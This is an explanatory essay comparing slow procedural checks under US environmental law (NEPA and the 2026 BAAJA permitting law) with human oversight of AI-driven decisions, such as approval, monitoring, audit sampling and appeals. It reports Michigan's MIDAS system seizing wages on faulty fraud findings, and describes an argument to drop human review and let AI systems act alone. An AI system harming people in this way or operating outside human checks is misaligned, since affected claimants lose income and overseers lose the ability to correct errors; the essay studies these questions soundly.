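# Do slow procedural checks catch errors that faster AI decision-making would miss?

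## How infrastructure approvals and AI-driven decisions are checked

Procedural friction means required steps, such as review, comment, approval or appeal, that delay when a decision takes effect or becomes final. Governments require these steps for decisions that are expensive or hard to undo, like where to build a highway, whether to allow a mine, or whether to end a family's benefits. The steps give someone else a chance to notice a mistake, but they also delay decisions that contain no mistakes.

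Companies and public offices now face this old trade-off in a new form when they practice AI delegation, which means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person or office used to make. The system can finish cases much faster than people can review them. If a benefits office uses one to settle 10,000 claims a day, and a careful human review takes five minutes per claim, reviewing them all would take 833 hours, a full day's work for about 104 people. The office can hire those people, review only some of the claims, or stop reviewing them. Which of these is sensible depends partly on whether slow procedural checks catch errors that faster AI decision-making would miss.

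Large infrastructure projects in the United States provide a long record for studying whether slow procedural checks catch errors. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act, and the process produces drafts, public comments, final decisions and court rulings that researchers can compare. Although a power line differs greatly from a benefits claim, both can pass through a checkpoint, where a person or body outside the original decision can stop, change or return it.

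### One project on its way through NEPA

A company planning a 120-mile power line, part of it across federal land run by the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), would need BLM's permission to cross. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies to projects that are on federal land or water, need a federal regulator's approval, or use federal money (Liscow, 2025, *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*). BLM would therefore have to choose a level of NEPA review for the line.

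The lightest level of review is the categorical exclusion, which covers kinds of action that normally have no significant effect on the environment. It takes days or weeks. The middle level is the environmental assessment, which an agency writes when it expects no significant effects or does not know how significant they will be. If the agency finds none, it issues a "finding of no significant impact" and the project can go ahead. If significant effects look likely, the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS), a detailed study of the project, the plausible alternatives and the effects of each.

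Most federal actions don't require an environmental impact statement (EIS). In *NEPA by the Numbers*, an analysis for the non-profit Clean Air Task Force, Zapatka and Landau (2026) examined about 31,500 energy-related reviews and found that 91% were categorical exclusions and the other 9% were environmental assessments or impact statements. Exclusions made up 96% of reviews at the Department of Energy and 87% at the Bureau of Land Management. Liscow reports that, across all types of project, agencies completed an average of 142 impact statements a year from 2010 to 2018, compared with roughly 9,300 assessments a year over a similar period.

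These counts can mislead because the dataset has a nearly complete set of exclusions and assessments only for the Department of Energy and BLM, and many of the exclusions cover office matters or research grants that involve no construction. The counts also don't reflect project size. Zapatka and Landau found that larger solar projects were more likely to get the heavier reviews, and a few very large projects can matter more than thousands of small ones. The long, contested reviews that people usually have in mind when they argue about NEPA are therefore rare by count, and research on them describes big and often controversial projects.

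The imagined power line is one of those. BLM first publishes a notice of intent, which tells the public that an EIS is coming. It then asks residents, other agencies and interest groups which effects and alternative routes it should study, a step called scoping. Next, it publishes a draft EIS and takes comments, customarily for at least 45 days, according to a House Natural Resources Committee hearing memo (2024). BLM then publishes a final EIS, waits 30 days and issues a record of decision, which states what it chose and why. If something important was missing or has changed, the agency may have to redo part of the study, which is called supplementation. An opponent can still sue after the process is complete.

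The company will probably need other permissions as well. One project may require authorizations from several federal agencies, a consultation under the Endangered Species Act, and state or local approvals (Congressional Research Service, 2026). One of these other checks may still catch a mistake that the NEPA review misses.

### What NEPA requires and what a court reviews

NEPA governs how an agency decides but leaves the decision itself to the agency. BLM could report in its EIS that its preferred route will ruin a stretch of wildlife habitat and still approve the route. Courts have long read the act this way, and Congress has now moved to write the principle into the statute. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the sponsors' revised text of the permitting bill that became law in December, calls the product of a review an "informational document" and states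 that the act mandates no particular outcome.

In a NEPA case, the usual test is whether the agency acted arbitrarily or capriciously, which Waters (2026), in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*, describes as whether it properly considered the issues that the law required it to address. The judge does not decide whether the power line is a good idea. Liscow argues that judges still had wide discretion in practice, because under the doctrine of "hard look" review they examined the agency's whole record and could set a decision aside over a single neglected factor.

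Courts used to have strong remedies for a flawed review. They could cancel the project's approval or forbid construction until the agency had fixed the review. Opponents commonly asked the court to halt construction during the case, and a successful suit typically stopped it at least until the agency had revised its review.

### The law in December 2026

Much of this changed in 2023, when Congress passed the Fiscal Responsibility Act. The act gave agencies two years to finish an environmental impact statement (EIS) and one year to finish an environmental assessment. If an agency misses its deadline, the applicant can ask a court to set a new one. The act also limited an EIS to 150 pages, or 300 for a proposal of "extraordinary complexity," and an assessment to 75 pages, not counting appendices.

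In April 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, withdrew its government-wide regulations. Agencies now rely on their own procedures, so the 45-day and 30-day periods in the walk-through are from the older practice and may not bind every agency today. Zapatka and Landau write that agencies have recently reduced their requirements for taking and acting on input from the public and Tribes.

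The Supreme Court then decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway for carrying oil, on May 29, 2025. Opponents wanted the railway's environmental impact statement to cover the drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. The Court held that the agency did not have to study either, and it told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on which effects a review covers and in how much detail.

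In October 2026, the law professor Farber (2026) wrote in *What's Left of NEPA?* that the past three years had dramatically weakened NEPA. Five weeks later, on December 3, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) called it the biggest overhaul in decades. The Senate had passed it 62–33 and the House 249–176. Most Democrats in both chambers voted no, although two Democratic senators helped write it, as Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reported.

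BAAJA changes both the start and the end of the NEPA process. At the start, fewer projects will get a detailed review because the law narrows the definition of a "major federal action," the trigger for NEPA, and creates new categorical exclusions. *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson, 2026) lists some of the activities these exclusions would cover, including certain gas pipeline work, geothermal tests and small infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a summary of the bill as introduced, adds that an equivalent state or tribal review could replace a NEPA document.

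The change is sharper at the end of the process, in court. The table draws on Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) and on a memo by the lawyer and critic Bookbinder (2026) about the bill as introduced.

| | Before December 3, 2026 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Up to six years | 150 days |
| Who can sue | Anyone whom the action harms, over an issue that any commenter raised | Only people who raised the issue themselves during the comment period and who allege "direct harm" |
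| Which court | Usually a federal district court | A federal court of appeals |
| Remedy for a flawed review | The court could cancel the approval, halt construction or return the review | The court can only return the review, and the approval stays in force |
| Halt while the case runs | Possible on NEPA grounds | Not on NEPA grounds alone |

The 150-day limit covers suits filed from December 3 onward. The commenting rule exempts projects whose comment periods had already taken place, an exemption the sponsors added late, according to the Senate *ENR and EPW Democrats' Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*. Agencies have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures. The remedy rule has a precursor in the SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025. That bill would also have allowed courts only to send a review back to the agency, which would have had 180 days to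 correct it, according to IFP's *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*.

A resident who spots a mistake in BLM's flood analysis for the power line therefore has to raise it during the comment period and then sue within five months of the decision. If she wins, the court can still send the review back to BLM for correction, but it can no longer stop the project because of the mistake, so crews keep building in the meantime.

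Lawyers disagree about how much of the check remains. Bookbinder expects agencies to put minimal effort into their reviews, since even a lost case will carry no risk for the project. The law firm Arnold & Porter, commissioned by an advocacy group that supported the bill (C2ES Action, 2026), concluded that the act, with some exceptions, does not change the relief courts can grant under other permitting statutes, and that agencies will still want a sound NEPA analysis to defend those permits. Bookbinder concedes that the new remedy rule departs less from recent practice than it seems to. Judges had already grown reluctant to cancel permits over a poor review, because the agency would usually redo the paperwork and reach the same result. The provisions are days old, so nobody has yet seen how courts or agencies will behave under them.

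### Four checks on an AI-driven decision

An organization that delegates decisions to an AI system can place a checkpoint before the decision takes effect, while the system works, or afterwards.

Approval before action is the check most like a permit, because nothing the system proposes happens until a person agrees. In the benefits office, a caseworker would confirm each refusal before the letter went out. This is the only one of the four checks that can prevent every wrong decision from taking effect, and the only one that needs the 104 reviewers.

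With monitoring, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, much as a court could once halt construction while a case was under way. One person can watch many decisions, but the check works only if problems become visible early and stopping the system still helps. A supervisor who sees refusals double by mid-morning can suspend the system, though she will probably not notice a few dozen wrong refusals scattered across a normal day.

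In sampling afterwards, an auditor closely examines some of the finished decisions. The NEPA sequence has no similar step. If 1% of the 10,000 daily claims go wrong, an auditor who examines 100 random claims will find about one of the day's 100 errors. The other 99 go uncorrected unless the errors share a cause. If the system misreads one type of payslip, for example, an auditor who finds one such error can then check all the claims with that type of payslip.

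An appeal, like a NEPA lawsuit, relies on the person affected to look for errors. Appeals do not delay decisions that nobody disputes, and the person who appeals often knows facts that the office lacks. A claimant who is wrongly refused has a reason to appeal, but she must learn of the refusal, understand it and have the energy to dispute it. Appeals catch almost no overpayments, because a claimant who receives too much money has no reason to complain.

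### What counts as a caught error

A checkpoint might find at least three kinds of error. A decision can rest on wrong facts or analysis, as when BLM's map puts the edge of a floodplain half a mile off or an AI system reads a yearly income as a monthly one. It can break the law, as when an agency skips a required step or a system refuses a claim on a ground that the statute does not allow. Or it can be a harmful choice, one that is lawfully made and based on correct facts but does more damage than an available alternative. People will often disagree about which choices are harmful, because they weigh considerations such as habitat and cheaper electricity differently.

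NEPA lawsuits address breaches of law, including analysis poor enough to be arbitrary, but they cannot correct a harmful choice that the agency has fully studied and disclosed. Judging whether "review works" therefore requires knowing which of these errors the review was able to correct.

A caught error, in the strict sense, is a real mistake that a checkpoint found, that would otherwise have stood, and whose correction changed the result. This makes four conditions:

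1. A mistake existed.
2. The step in question found it.
3. Nothing else would have found it in time.
4. The result changed because of the correction.

The fourth condition has a counterpart in German law. Liscow reports that German courts set aside a permit only if the assessment contained an obvious error that influenced its outcome. The third condition is usually the hardest to establish, because it concerns something that did not happen.

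A dispute in Nevada shows how far a successful challenge can be from meeting all four. BLM approved the first data center on federal land by relying on a review done for a solar power plant. An appeals board inside the Department of the Interior put the approval on hold and found that environmental groups were likely to show a violation of NEPA, according to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*. The data center itself may not change, because BLM could carry out a proper review and approve the same building on the same site.

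Conversely, a decision can change even though nobody caught an error. In the imagined power line case, BLM's draft EIS describes the first route accurately, but the owners of a nearby resort object to the view, and BLM moves four miles of the line behind a ridge. Comparing the draft with the record of decision would show that public comment changed the project, but the draft contained no mistake. If the new stretch costs more and cuts through a wetland that the old one avoided, the comment period has produced a false stop, meaning a sound decision that a checkpoint blocks, delays or makes worse.

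In a variation on this case, the draft overlooked a protected bird's nest on the first route, and BLM moved the line because a commenter pointed it out. The comment period caught an error if the crews would otherwise have cut down the tree. But if another permit already required the company to survey for nests before construction, the surveyors would have found the nest anyway, and the comment period only led to its being found sooner.

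## The argument for keeping slow checks

Defenders of environmental review often begin by arguing that it is ordinary prudence. The environmental news site The Revelator compares NEPA to looking into a company's risks before investing a million dollars in it. A review has someone other than the decision-maker examine the plan, and it also delays the plan from taking effect. These two effects, independent scrutiny and delay, are easy to confuse.

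Scrutiny and delay usually come together, but an organization could have one without the other. Suppose outsiders could review the imagined power line overnight, as thoroughly as BLM's process does over years. Any benefits of review that remained would come from scrutiny, and the rest from delay. Defenders of slow checks rarely draw this distinction, but it matters for AI-driven decisions, where review could also be very fast.

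Eric Biber, a law professor, gives the fullest recent account of NEPA's possible benefits, though he doubts several of them. In *Why do we have NEPA?* (2025), which opens a series of seven blog posts, he notes that the act's benefits, if any, are diffuse and indirect because it sets no environmental standards that a project must meet.

### Finding out what a project will do

The most familiar argument is that review makes an agency find things out. Bear and Lawrence (2025), in *What's So Special About NEPA?*, contrast the act with laws that set minimum standards. The Clean Water Act forbids an agency to let a river fall below a certain quality, while NEPA requires the agency to describe what the river will be like if the project goes ahead and under other plans. They trace many of NEPA's most dramatic successes to the study of alternatives, which pushed officials beyond their first idea.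 Bear was general counsel of the Council on Environmental Quality under four administrations, and Lawrence spent 34 years at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

Review can also reveal harms that no other law covers. In *NEPA as an environmental back-stop*, Biber gives the example of a highway, which destroys the habitat under its own lanes but may do far more damage indirectly, through the development it makes possible nearby. Other harms are cumulative, as when many small sources of pollution add up in one watershed. Biber thinks reviews have handled indirect effects fairly well and cumulative effects inadequately, partly because the small sources may have gone untracked.

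The simplest version of this argument is that officials who learn of a harm will change their plans. Biber's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* calls this view perhaps naïve. Congress passed NEPA partly because many people believed agencies did not care enough about the environment, and an agency that does not care can file the new information away without changing its plans.

The time needed to gather information depends only on the work involved. Surveying the birds along the power line's route in every season takes a year, but a computer might combine existing maps in minutes, and Biber expects AI to make cumulative analysis much easier. Much of the current waiting produces no information. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of "Delays"*, which summarizes a review of more than 40 documents, attributes most delays to causes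 such as tight budgets and poor coordination between authorities.

### Knowledge from outside and inside the agency

Andrew Mergen defended agencies in NEPA cases during 33 years at the Department of Justice. He saw the process slow major decisions and produce overlong documents, but he still values it. In a 2025 podcast from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Breaking Down Recent Changes to NEPA from Agencies, Congress, and the Courts*, he explained that the act is based on the assumption that members of the public may know things officials need to know and don't.

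The Department of Energy's *Los Alamos Site-wide EIS Analyzed Wildfire Impacts, Prompted Mitigation Actions* (2000) describes such a case. The department's draft environmental impact statement (EIS) for its nuclear laboratory in New Mexico left out wildfire because an initial screening had rated a major fire implausible. A forester from the nearby national forest raised the danger at a public hearing, and the Department of the Interior raised it in writing, both citing a recent Forest Service report. The final EIS estimated that such a fire would occur about once in ten years. Staff then cut down trees near key buildings and replaced the wooden pallets under drums of waste with aluminum ones. In May 2000, a fire burned about 9,000 acres of the site.

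This comes close to a caught error in the strict sense, although the account is the department's own. However, the danger might have come to light in time anyway, since the Forest Service had already written its report. The commenters also worked for other parts of the government, so a quick exchange between departments might have been enough to reveal it.

Members of the public need more time to check a draft. Xuereb (2026), in *The Price of Speed*, describes a retired test pilot who found mathematical errors in a 1,500-page draft environmental impact statement on introducing foreign oysters into Chesapeake Bay. The errors had understated the risk by several orders of magnitude, and the agencies eventually decided against the oysters. Xuereb takes the story from a collection of NEPA success stories, so it does not show how often this happens. It does show that an overnight review could miss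 such errors if it left volunteers no time to read the draft. The comment period needs to be long enough for that reading, but the months of waiting before and after it do not help the volunteers.

Biber also values comments mainly as a source of information. In *What are the benefits of NEPA?* (2025), he doubts that the people who take part represent the wider public. His reasoning could justify dropping the comment period where an agency has already gathered enough information, for example while writing a land-use plan for the same area.

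Review can also bring new knowledge into an agency. Biber imagines an agency that builds dams and employs mostly civil engineers. If it has to study a dam's effects on fish, it must hire fisheries scientists, who probably care about fish and will argue for them internally. He cites a study that found this kind of change at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. These specialists need to see a plan before managers commit to it, but they don't have to be slow. An overnight review by outsiders might weaken their influence, because the agency would have less reason to employ them.

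Biber's other indirect route, taken from the legal scholar Brad Karkkainen, does depend on slowness. Because a full EIS is a burden, agencies have a reason to design projects that do not need one. BLM might move the power line away from a wetland so that a shorter environmental assessment is enough. If an EIS took one night, BLM would have little reason to move the line. But the same burden can also discourage useful work, such as thinning a forest to reduce the risk of fire.

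### Pressure from the public and the courts

An agency that does not care about a harm may still care about voters. In *NEPA as a political tool*, Biber describes how an environmental impact statement can reveal drawbacks in a project that its backers had presented as having almost none. Residents object, and elected officials then pressure the agency. This works only if journalists and local groups spread the news, people feel strongly enough to act, and politicians respond. Biber suspects it works less well for high-profile projects, whose backers have more at stake, and when the parties are strongly divided. He found little systematic evidence either way. It is also hard to tell whether a review created the opposition or existing opponents used the review.

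Residents can put political pressure on an agency only if it publishes its draft decision and leaves them time to organize before the final commitment. In *NEPA and Democracy* (2025), Farber concedes that impatience with slow procedures is sometimes justified, but he argues that secret decisions are no solution. An agency could shorten its review considerably and still publish the draft.

The threat of a lawsuit can make officials careful even if nobody ever sues. Biber writes in *NEPA as a veto point* (2025) that without this threat, agencies could produce general statements with little or no information. Lawrence reports from his own career that thorough documents protected agency decisions and careless ones undid them.

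Xuereb explains that officials might need such a threat because the people who approve a project seldom face consequences if it fails. Before the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, the Bureau of Reclamation had dismissed the risk of failure as too remote to analyze in its environmental impact statement (EIS). The collapse killed eleven people, and no designer or builder lost a job over it. The case supports Xuereb's point about incentives, but it also shows that an agency can complete an EIS and still miss the most important danger.

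A legal threat needs a consequence, but not necessarily a slow one. A court that ruled within a month and could cancel an approval would give BLM a strong reason to be careful. In practice, though, much of the old threat was delay, because a judge could halt construction. Biber acknowledges that opponents can sue simply to make a project late and expensive, and that agencies respond by "bullet proofing" their documents, adding analysis that may cost far more than it is worth.

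Cutting review might also save less time than reformers expect. After the *Seven County* decision, Kranz and Perls (2025) warned that agencies that sharply cut public comment could face more lawsuits and other opposition, and so take longer overall. They wrote before BAAJA restricted who can sue and what a court can do, so their warning about lawsuits is probably weaker now.

### What only time can provide

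Some benefits of slow checks come from the delay itself, so an overnight review would lose them. New facts may emerge, a political mood may fade, or a government may change its mind before construction makes the decision permanent.

Xuereb's longest example is about nearly 16 million tons of radioactive waste from a uranium operation on the bank of the Colorado River in Utah. In 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a plan to leave it there permanently. Over the next two decades, opponents sued under NEPA, the company went bankrupt, and the Department of Energy took over the site. In 2005 the department recommended moving the waste, and by 2023 it had removed more than 14 million tons. Xuereb credits the long fight with protecting the river. But a faster review that reached the same answer would have been better, because the waste sat beside the river throughout that fight, and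 federal scientists found contamination near the shore was already lethal to fish.

Delay helps more clearly when an official is under pressure to decide. Bear and Lawrence quote Energy Secretary James Watkins, who told a House committee in 1992 that he thanked God for NEPA because he had faced many pressures to make a choice that would have been wrong for the country. An unfinished review gives an official a lawful reason to wait. Chen and Schmidt (2024) describe a similar effect in everyday life, where a waiting period can give people time to calm down before they decide, and a small obstacle can interrupt a habit.

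Slow procedures also make it harder for each new administration to reverse the last one's policies. Biber sees some value in this, since companies invest more readily when policy is stable. Whether it helps the environment depends on the policy. Slow procedures may protect old forests from a sudden increase in logging, but they may also delay work that would protect those forests from fire.

Biber concludes his series by arguing for keeping NEPA, mainly because it covers harms that other laws miss. He would seriously consider changing how it applies to individual projects that benefit the environment on balance, and he would move more of the review to the planning stage. He also admits that the drawbacks of review are obvious, while its benefits are hard to measure.

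### The parallel case for checking AI-driven decisions

Several arguments for slow checks also apply to human checks on AI-driven decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons a lawmaker might require a person to take part in an automated decision. Correcting errors, taking responsibility and slowing the process down are separate reasons on the list, so a person could do one without the others.

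Errors matter more when one system handles every case. Suppose the benefits office's system misreads a type of payslip that appears in 2% of claims. It will get 200 of each day's 10,000 claims wrong. A caseworker who made the same mistake would get about two of her roughly 96 daily claims wrong, and her colleagues might well read the payslip correctly. An independent test on a few hundred old claims could reveal the system's mistake in an afternoon, so the argument supports scrutiny before launch more than a delay in each case.

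The people affected may also know facts that the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that the patient can receive a blood transfusion. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, but a doctor who knows the patient can correct it. Most systems cannot accurately assess their own limits and so may not hand over to a person when they should, according to *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of work by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator.

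Claimants need time to reply, but that time is useless if they never see the question. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. MIDAS sent out questionnaires and waited for answers, but the questionnaires went to mailboxes that people often did not check. If no answer came, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found an error rate of 93%. The rate was still 44% where a human reviewer had taken part, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

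Someone must also answer for the result. According to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), which summarizes the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), that person must have the information to understand a decision and the authority to override it without fear of punishment. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024), Levitina calls human oversight a fundamental safeguard but finds that EU law does too little to ensure its quality.

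Accountability requires a person with real authority and enough time to understand the case, but no further delay. Without that authority, the person becomes someone to blame for a fault in the system. Crootof and colleagues point out that Boeing initially blamed the pilots after two 737 Max crashes, before investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight controls.

The argument for delay itself is strongest when a decision is hard to undo. If a benefits office stops a family's payments today, the family may lose its home before an appeal succeeds, and repaying the money later will not get the home back. If the decision takes effect only after 30 days, the family can appeal first. An instant review by a second AI system might catch some of the errors an appeal would, but it would not give the family a chance to point out errors that both systems missed.

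This reasoning does not support a slow check on every decision. In a checklist published in May, EDPS (2026) called for formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepted lighter methods where it is low. The benefits office might therefore wait 30 days before it ends a family's payments, but let the system send a request for a missing payslip at once.

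## The arguments for removing checks or moving them

Critics of American permitting agree that it requires too many steps, but they disagree about what should replace them. Some would remove steps and let officials who answer mainly to elected politicians decide. Others would do more of the checking early, while a plan is still easy to change, and give opponents fewer chances to sue at the end. Versions of both proposals appear in the debate over human review of AI-driven decisions, along with some arguments that apply only to fast machines.

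### Harm from delay

In *The Procedure Fetish*, the law professor Bagley (2019) made the case for removing procedural steps mainly to liberals. When Republicans in Congress proposed extra procedure for new regulations, Democrats objected that it would stop agencies from protecting people. Bagley asked why Democrats did not reach the obvious conclusion that removing existing procedure would help agencies protect people.

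Bagley argues that small steps add up because each one needs attention from a manager who already oversees several other projects, so even a minor requirement can leave a plan waiting in a queue. While it waits, opponents organize, and an election or the departure of a key official can end it. Since a delayed decision leaves things as they are, Bagley concludes that procedure favors the status quo. That is a problem when the status quo is dangerous, and he cites climate change and antibiotic resistance as risks that a slow government will address too late.

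According to the Niskanen Center, a think tank, "abundance liberals" such as the journalist Ezra Klein have embraced Bagley's argument. In *Abundance* (2025), Klein and Derek Thompson urge liberals to judge government by whether it delivers things like housing and clean energy. The lawyer Howard (2025), in *Escape from Quicksand*, quotes Klein's inquiry into a small public toilet in San Francisco that cost about $200,000 but had a budget of $1.7 million. Klein found that the design needed a round of meetings with residents, then approval from six city bodies and the electric utility. Xuereb opposes the recent cuts to NEPA but accepts that they grew partly out of good-faith calls to build housing and public transportation faster.

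The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, is most concerned about projects that nobody proposes. Its *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* (2024) argues that some developers never apply because they cannot know whether a review will take two years or ten. The paper calls the result an "invisible graveyard." It also counts work that agencies put off, such as treating forests to prevent severe wildfires. As many as 80 million acres of American forest need this treatment, and the Forest Service has to complete reviews before it can thin or burn them.

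IFP acknowledges that nobody can count the projects in an invisible graveyard. Defenders of review can't count the bad projects it may have discouraged, either. The argument from delay also depends on most of the delayed plans being sound and on review being what delays them, and its supporters often assume both. The Center for Progressive Reform, as described earlier, attributes most delay to other causes, such as tight budgets.

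### Who uses the procedure

Critics also argue that procedure mostly helps people who are already organized or rich. Bagley collected 106 court challenges to federal regulations in Washington, D.C., from 2015 and 2016. Regulated companies and their trade associations brought 66 of them, while public interest groups took part in 30. He also cites a study that found industry groups had 170 times as many contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as public interest groups did before the agency published its draft rules.

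These figures do not apply directly to permitting, where a company usually wants the approval and its neighbors may not. They also weaken the case for removing formal steps, because the imbalance was about two to one in court but 170 to one in the informal meetings, letters and calls that came before the public process. If an agency dropped the formal steps, more of the influence might move to those private contacts. Bagley answers that court rulings helped push the real debate into that early stage by making it risky for agencies to change a rule much after publishing a draft.

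In a 2023 paper, Liscow and the economist Leah Brooks found that after NEPA passed, highways began to cost more in richer areas than in poorer ones. Liscow cautions that the timing does not prove that NEPA was the cause.

Two cases show how the well-off can use delay. Cape Wind was a planned offshore wind farm within sight of expensive beachfront homes in Massachusetts. IFP reports that the developer won 31 of 32 lawsuits, many backed by wealthy property owners, but still lost the project when investors and utilities gave up. Howard writes that the Teamsters union paid for an environmental group's lawsuit over the Bayonne Bridge near New York, hoping the delay would persuade the port authority to ban independent truckers.

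A challenger with selfish motives can still find a real mistake, so such cases do not settle whether the checks catch errors. They suggest, however, that mistakes are more likely to get attention when they affect people with lawyers.

### Documents written for judges

Many critics say that agencies write environmental reviews to survive lawsuits, and they often cite one lawyer's estimate that 90% of the detail serves that purpose. *Two Years, Not Ten Years* (Howard, 2015) attributes the estimate to E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, who thought that this share came from a desire to "cover any issue anyone may complain about." Howard gave no data for it, and Elliott was also one of the lawyers who advised on Howard's report without charge.

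Later writers have repeated the number, some more cautiously than others, without adding evidence for it. Liscow gives it as Elliott's estimate of "approximately 90 percent," while IFP writes that a former official "speculated" that the share might be that high.

The broader claim has better support. IFP cites a survey in which Forest Service staff said the likelihood of a lawsuit and the degree of public controversy influenced their NEPA decisions more than environmental impacts did. Howard describes a 10,000-page assessment of the Bayonne Bridge project, although the plan was only to raise the roadway on its existing foundations. The assessment included a study of historic buildings, none of which the project touched. But some of the pages an agency writes out of fear will contain facts that readers need, so its motive does not show how many pages it could safely cut.

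### Officials with authority to decide

Howard thinks reformers who only trim procedures will fail, because nobody in the system has the power to end an argument. In 2016 he asked about 20 officials at the White House a question: if the 16 agencies on a new permitting council disagreed, who would decide? They told him nobody had that authority, because giving it to anyone would be too dangerous.

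He would give one agency the final decision on each type of project, under White House oversight for federal permits. Courts would intervene only if officials exceeded their legal powers or carried out a review so poor that it was arbitrary. A review lasting weeks, held after the decision, would replace the years of process that now precede it. An independent board would comment on priorities and delays and defend officials who made unpopular but sensible choices.

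Howard holds up the repair of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia as a model. In June 2023 a fuel truck caught fire under the highway and a section collapsed. Pennsylvania's governor suspended the usual rules, the state hired a contractor it already knew, and crews filled the gap with lightweight recycled glass. The road reopened after 12 days. The case shows how fast a government can build when officials take responsibility, but the crews were replacing a road on its old site, so nobody had to decide whose neighborhood a new highway should cross.

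Bagley would also rely more on politics. He stresses that Congress and the president can still restrain an agency after legal procedures are removed. This may work for harmful choices that voters can see, but it seems less likely to work for technical mistakes. A senator may object to an unpopular dam but will rarely recheck the arithmetic in its risk assessment. Howard's review after the decision can correct only what is still reversible. It would come too late if BLM discovered its mistake after the power line's towers were already standing in a wetland.

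### Fewer lawsuits in exchange for earlier planning

Liscow (2025), in *The law and economics of permitting*, wants to keep more of the checking but do it earlier. He separates the government's power to decide from its capacity to plan and argues that the United States is weak in both. If Congress strengthened only the power to decide, agencies could push through poor plans more easily. He therefore proposes a "green bargain," in which opponents lose some of their ability to sue while agencies get more planning staff and consult a wider range of people earlier.

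The argument for moving checks earlier is that agencies have often settled on a design before the official review starts, so comments on a draft cannot easily improve it. According to IFP, agencies settle early partly because a major change during the review could force them to start again. When New York replaced the Tappan Zee Bridge, Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration chose its preferred design in private and began looking for a contractor before the environmental impact statement was complete.

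Liscow proposes requiring agencies to seek out everyone a project affects, including those who would benefit from it, ideally before the review begins. Agencies might convene a representative group of citizens or pay compensation to neighbors. In suburban Detroit, the government satisfied local activists by building large plazas over a highway, though cash and a simple footbridge might have cost far less. Under the proposal, if a majority of a state's legislature approved a project, possibly including a majority of each party, nobody could challenge its NEPA review in court.

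The weak point is enforcement. Liscow would not let anyone sue over poor early consultation, because such lawsuits would bring back the delay. He expects political pressure and professional habit to make agencies consult properly, and notes that they already do much early outreach that no law requires. He concedes that agencies might become careless, and that limiting lawsuits too much would weaken the courts' ability to restrain abuses of power.

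BAAJA, the new permitting law, includes several of the limits on lawsuits that Liscow discusses, such as the 150-day deadline and direct review by an appeals court. Progress on public input, the other half of the bargain, is harder to find, since Zapatka and Landau reported recent cuts to it.

### The German rule on errors that matter

One of Liscow's proposals is to move American courts toward the German rule mentioned earlier, under which a court voids a permit only if an obvious error influenced the outcome.

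Under this rule, omitting a paragraph about traffic would not void the imagined power line's permit if BLM would have chosen the same route anyway, but mapping a floodplain in the wrong place would void it if BLM would otherwise have moved the line.

The rule is hard to apply. A judge has to work out what the agency would have done without the mistake, and an agency that wants its project will say that it would have done the same. The rule also depends on what "obvious" means. If it means obvious to an ordinary reader, the rule would excuse the errors that the retired test pilot found deep in the oyster study, but those errors would count if it means that the agency's own documents reveal them.

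Germany also differs in ways that make a narrow rule safer. Howard reports that specialist judges hear these cases and investigate the facts themselves, and that the public takes part extensively while a project is being developed. Opponents had only a month to sue when he wrote. A country that copied the limits without the specialist judges or the early participation would have a weaker check than Germany's. The details may have changed, since Liscow relies on an article from 2001. The Reason Foundation's *Reforming Environmental Litigation* reports that Germany passed sweeping reforms of infrastructure litigation in 2023.

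Germany also lets some builders start before they have a final permit. The authority must expect to approve the project, and the company must agree to pay for any damage and to restore the site if the authority refuses. Tesla used this procedure for its factory near Berlin. The approach suits cases where money can repair the harm, and asking whether it can could also help an organization decide which AI-driven decisions may take effect before anyone reviews them.

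### AI systems produce more decisions than people can review

People who want less human review of AI often say only that the review is too slow. This can mean several things, and each depends on different facts.

One complaint is about volume. In *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks with AI*, an excerpt from his 2026 book, Cheek argues that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that keep a person in decisions a machine "could have made yesterday." He means decisions about prices, supply routes and customer questions, which in a large company may wait for a meeting or go through several layers of management.

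The volume argument holds only if there is no good way to choose a smaller set of decisions to review. If the benefits office refuses 1,500 of its 10,000 daily claims, it could check every refusal with 16 people, instead of the 104 it would need to check every claim. It would miss the overpayments, but it would protect the claimants whom a mistake could hurt most.

Cheek accepts that checking is necessary at first. He describes a "reliability tax," a period in which employees spend longer auditing an AI system's work than they would have spent doing it themselves. He argues that companies that persist can eventually trust the system to act alone. This works if good performance during the audit predicts good performance later, which is doubtful when the tasks change or the company replaces the underlying model.

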